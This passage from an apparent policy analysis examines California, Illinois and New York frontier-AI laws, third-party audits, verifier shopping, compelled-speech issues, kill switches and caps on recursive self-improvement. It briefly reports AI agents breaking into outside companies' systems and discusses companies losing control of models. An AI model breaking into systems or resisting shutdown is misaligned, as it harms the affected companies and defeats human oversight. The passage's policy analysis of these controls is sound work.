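SB 1047 would have let the state go to court to stop the sales. The Attorney General could have used the two-hour test result, the experts and the competitor's stricter rule as evidence that the risk was unreasonable. The company would have argued that water plants can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses, and that nobody had attacked one with it. The company might have won, but a judge would have had to consider whether the release was safe enough. If the judge had also found an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached $100 million for a $1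 billion training run.

In this case, the disclosures help provide evidence for later rules, because without them the experts might not know about the 24 hours or the two hours. But if the company releases the model in early October 2026 and the legislature passes an ordinary bill the following year, the new law takes effect in January 2028, about 15 months after the release. An urgent bill could take effect immediately, but it would need a two-thirds vote.

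SB 1047 would also have produced evidence, including audit reports, so this argument is a stronger case for preferring SB 53 to no law than for preferring it to the vetoed bill. The argument has hardly been tested so far, as the state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due in 2027. OpenAI's request for a stronger law followed a public cyberattack, not a pattern that officials had found in companies' filings. The Department of Technology's yearly review may not help either, because its required recommendations concern which models and companies the law covers, not how safe they must be.

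Negligence law gives nobody a claim for damages when a model is released, because nobody has been hurt yet. If a criminal later uses the model to poison a town's water, the victims can sue, and SB 53 will have helped them. Transformer points out that published safety policies create a record that judges and juries can use to decide what counts as reasonable care. In this example, the record would show that the company knew an attack took two hours but allowed itself 24 hours to respond. The company would blame the criminal, but courts can hold a careless defendant responsible for a foreseeable crime.

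Some victims would still get nothing. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income if they had suffered no injury or property damage. A café that had to close for two weeks because its town had no safe water might be unable to recover its lost income for the same reason. If the total damage exceeded what the company and its insurers could pay, even injured residents might not be fully compensated. The prospect of lawsuits would still give a rich company a reason to be careful, but that reason would be weaker if the company thought an attack was unlikely or that victims would struggle to prove their case.

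The state could try to act earlier by arguing that the release was a public nuisance or an unfair business practice. Bonta is making similar arguments against OpenAI, but his case involves a cyberattack and allegedly misleading assurances. In this example, the company has told the truth and nobody has yet attacked a water plant.

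## Independent verification: between a certificate and a self-written rule

The company in the water-plant example would have passed an audit that checked only whether it had followed its framework. Verification means that somebody independent of a developer examines its records, staff or models and reports a conclusion, so its value depends on what that person has to find out. Suppose a hotel's own rules tell the staff to test the pool's chlorine twice a day. An inspector could ask whether the staff did so, whether twice a day is enough, or whether the water is safe to swim in this afternoon. An AI verifier has a similar choice:

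- compliance: did the company follow its framework?
- adequacy: would the framework keep catastrophic risk low enough if the company followed it?
- safety: is this particular model safe to use or release?

A compliance auditor can work from access logs, test records and interviews. Judging adequacy also requires deciding which precautions work and how much risk is tolerable. Judging whether a model is safe partly means predicting what strangers will do with it.

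Checking "compliance" can be harder than it sounds, because the word's meaning depends on the law. An auditor checking compliance with SB 1047's duty of care, for example, would also have had to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

### The old certificate with a different signature

Early versions of SB 1047 asked the developer to determine that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, and a verifier who declares a model safe makes much the same finding. An outside team has less reason than the developer to overlook a bad result, but it can also miss a capability, and it usually has less time with the model and knows less about how the developer trained it. A careful verifier, like a careful officer under SB 1047, would therefore sign a narrower statement than "this model is safe", such as "our six biologists had full access for 20 working days and could not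 get useful help with a weapon".

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a certification scheme. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models as safe and to withdraw the certificate from any model that stopped meeting their requirements. According to the summaries of the bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured somebody who then sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Certification would therefore have given developers some protection under reasonable care, the outside standard to which the final SB 1047 had held them.

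McNerney later dropped both the certificates and the presumption. By June 2026 the bill instead called for a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with existing law and a more demanding one for safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to write standards for every industry, and that the bill left unclear whether the standards would bind anyone. The final law includes neither the commission nor the standards.

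Some people in the industry now want a formal judgment of whether a model is safe. The committee quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants frontier models to be tested and audited as aircraft are, and wants the government to be able to block the release of models that fall short. In 2024, Anthropic opposed letting the state sue over a weak safety plan before anybody had been hurt.

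### Audits in Illinois, New York and California

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The law closely follows SB 53 but adds a yearly audit from January 2028. The law firm Akerman says the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents.

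The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act. Since the act penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, the audit covers whether the company followed that framework as well as whether it produced the required documents. The report must also describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it to certify the results. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send copies to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency.

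These audits should make it harder to hide a broken promise. Suppose a company gains $4 million by skipping a promised test, and an audit raises its chance of being caught from 25 to 90 percent. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, so the audit raises the highest expected fine for a later violation from $750,000 to $2.7 million. That is still less than the gain, although a published report of the lapse might also drive customers away.

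A compliance audit doesn't strengthen weak promises. A company that promises only "appropriate" safeguards could get a clean report every year, and readers who don't know what the auditor checked might conclude that its models are safe. Newsom's warning about "a false sense of security" would apply to such a report at least as well as it did to SB 1047.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has no such audit. DLA Piper describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement, and Latham & Watkins also finds no equivalent in the other two laws in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York arrived at a disclosure law much as California did, after its legislature had first passed a ban on dangerous releases.

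California has two laws on AI auditors, both signed on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public registry. From January 2029, anyone must register before selling an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This would probably include an audit of whether a lab was following its SB 53 framework.

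The auditor's report must cover the problems found, possible remedies and any gaps in the evidence. The auditor also signs a statement that the audit followed the law's rules, but the statement doesn't certify the model. The report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

Auditors can't check their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in it, so someone could do a lenient audit and apply to the client as soon as their work on it ends.

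The final SB 813 addresses safety more directly. It creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the state considers its staff, independence and conflicts of interest. The law disclaims any state endorsement of a model, and missing a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

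California did require other AI companies to undergo audits. The day after signing these two laws, Newsom signed another that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### What Newsom ordered and what his experts recommend

On 18 September, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, Newsom issued an executive order. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* instructs state agencies, not AI companies. It moves the deadline for SB 813's designation criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the auditor registry from January 2029 to December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts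 in 2029 because the statute sets that date.

The order also asked the Government Operations Agency for advice on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verifiers inside the labs of all large frontier developers;
- having verifiers check the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test regularly;
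- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more cases in which a company loses control of a model.

The agency's report, prepared with advice from four outside experts, came out on 18 November. It goes further than the order, which asked about standards that a *verifier* judged adequate, by recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it also recommends compulsory outside testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

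| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must a frontier developer accept an outside check? | What the outsider judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as amended | Law | No | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | Compliance |
| AB 1405 | Law, with registration compulsory from January 2029 | No | Compliance |
| SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by May 2027 | No | The risks of a model or system |
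| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force, but binds only state agencies | No | Nothing yet, since it only asked for advice |
| November 2026 report | Recommendation | Yes, if the legislature agrees | Compliance with state standards, and the safety of models |

If the state set its own standards, such as a minimum level of security, an auditor checking compliance would also learn whether the company met them. SB 1047 would have left the standard to a court. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would instead have licensed verifiers check compliance twice a year and assess whether the company's framework was adequate.

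The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects favorable reactions, including one from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. AVERI welcomes the combination of state standards and independent checks. It also agrees with the report that heavy spending on AI research should bring a company under the law whatever its revenue, which would close the gap in SB 53 for start-ups that spend far more than they earn.

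Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out that the report leaves the legislature to decide who chooses and pays the verifiers. SB 813 bars a verifier from accepting payment that depends on its findings, but it doesn't stop a company from looking for a lenient one. If five verifiers each independently have a 30 percent chance of approving a borderline framework, a company that can consult all five before choosing has about an 83 percent chance of finding at least one that will approve it (1 − 0.7^5). If the state assigned a verifier at random, the chance would be 30 percent.

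There may also be too few good verifiers. Trade groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", and *Trust but Verify* agrees that California needs to strengthen it. If a requirement starts before the field is ready, many auditors could sign off with little scrutiny, but without a requirement few people have a reason to enter the field. Illinois tried to address this by giving auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

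Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January 2027 on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. An ordinary bill passed that year would take effect in January 2028, the same month Illinois' audits begin. AVERI wants Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

### Whether audits avoid the compelled-speech problem

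| Measure | Who speaks | Is it public? | Who sets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as amended | The company | Yes, with redactions | Mostly the company |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company and its auditor | Yes, with redactions | Mostly the company |
| AB 1405 | The auditor | Not required | State law, which under SB 53 mostly means the company |
| SB 813 | The verifier | Not required for audit results | The verifier, with criteria from the state for its designation |
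| The order's idea of verified documents | The company and its verifier | The company's framework and transparency reports already are | The verifier |
| November 2026 report | The verifier, and the company where it must report | Depends on the legislation | The state |

Hiring an auditor and opening the files are conduct, not speech, so supporters can argue that an audit avoids the compelled-speech problem. The company doesn't have to give an opinion, and the auditor, who chose this line of work, gives its own. A restaurant can't cite the First Amendment to turn away a health inspector. Akerman thinks Illinois designed SB 315 with constitutional challenges in mind, and describes its disclosures as accounts of "internal processes and external events, not ideological positions".

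The argument is strongest for confidential compliance audits like those AB 1405 regulates. Illinois goes further by making the company publish the auditor's findings, in the auditor's words, on its own website. In 1986 the US Supreme Court stopped California from making the utility PG&E include a consumer group's newsletter with customers' bills. Illinois could reply that the newsletter advocated positions on public issues, while an audit concerns the company's own conduct.

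That reply works for a factual finding, such as "the lab gave outside testers six days instead of the promised ten", but less well for an opinion, such as "the lab's internal controls are weak". Illinois' auditors must assess internal controls in detail. If they also had to assess safety, a company might have to publish a prediction of catastrophe that it sincerely disagreed with. The state could remove much of this problem by publishing the audit reports itself.

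Even with an audit, developers in Illinois must still publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, which raise the same questions as in California. Akerman distinguishes SB 315 from AB 587, the social media law, by arguing that nobody seems to dispute the importance of having a policy on catastrophic risk. But people can agree that a company needs a policy and disagree about nearly everything in it. Akerman also wrote in June, before the Ninth Circuit treated forecasts of climate risk as opinions. That ruling doesn't bind federal courts in Illinois, which is in a different circuit, but it would matter to any similar law in California.

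If a court blocked the duty to write a framework, an auditor in Illinois would have little left to check. State standards would survive such a ruling, because a verifier could compare the company's conduct directly with the state's rules. The November proposal for baseline standards is therefore easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge than either SB 53 or SB 315, at least if the verifiers report to the state.

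A challenger might still cite the Ninth Circuit's objection to California's "delegating" to private companies "the controversial question" of what harms children, but that objection concerned judgments about other people's speech. It would apply to a verifier that decided which political opinions a chatbot could express, but not to one that tested whether a model could take over a water plant.

### Whether the standards would be clear enough

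Letting the state set the standard eases the compelled speech problem but raises the question of vagueness again. SB 315 mostly avoids that question as SB 53 does, by enforcing what the company wrote. Akerman notes that terms such as "meaningful human oversight" and "materially contribute" remain undefined, but expects a vagueness challenge to face "an uphill battle" because the penalties are civil.

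TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that Illinois would make private parties reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. It has a point, because the Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and few exist for AI. AB 1405 is more carefully worded and requires recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But an unclear auditing standard is mainly a problem for the auditor, because Illinois fines a developer for its own conduct, such as failing to hire an independent auditor or breaking its framework, not for an auditor's disapproval.

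Audits could give companies fairer notice. If a framework promises "robust testing" and the auditor reports that a single afternoon of tests doesn't meet that description, the company has a warning before the Attorney General sues. But it can't rely on a favorable report as assurance against a suit unless the law makes the auditor's reading binding on the state.

The order's idea of letting a verifier decide whether standards are adequate would be harder to defend. If one verifier accepted five days of outside testing and another insisted on 20, two identical labs would have different duties. Each lab would know its duty after hiring a verifier, so it might have fair notice, but a challenger could call the result arbitrary. The challenger could also argue that the legislature had unconstitutionally handed public power to private firms.

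The clarity of a baseline standard depends on its wording. "Ten working days of outside testing" is clear, while "adequate safeguards" is no more precise than SB 1047's "unreasonable risk". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Early verification would make a general standard easier to comply with, because a verifier present during training could tell a developer before release that its safeguards fell short.

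A shutdown order is clear, since it names a model and tells the company to turn it off. The greater danger is that officials will use the power arbitrarily. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, which is much narrower than a power to shut down any model that officials dislike. Under SB 1047 the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge first, so a law that lets officials act alone should at least give the company a prompt hearing afterward. The switch itself is one of the easier things for a verifier to check, since the verifier can order a test shutdown and time it.

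The cap on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest of these powers to define. The governor's office describes a model that can design its successor "without human input". Suppose a model chooses every experiment and writes all the code for its successor, while one engineer clicks "approve" each evening. The cap is plainly meant to prevent this, but the description, read literally, doesn't cover it because a human gave some input. A legislature could instead limit something measurable, such as the share of experiments that start without human review. Companies might argue that such a limit restricts their research and code, but it wouldn't force them to say anything. A duty to report on automated research would force them to, and it would be legally safer if it required the number of unreviewed experiments rather than a prediction of where they might lead.
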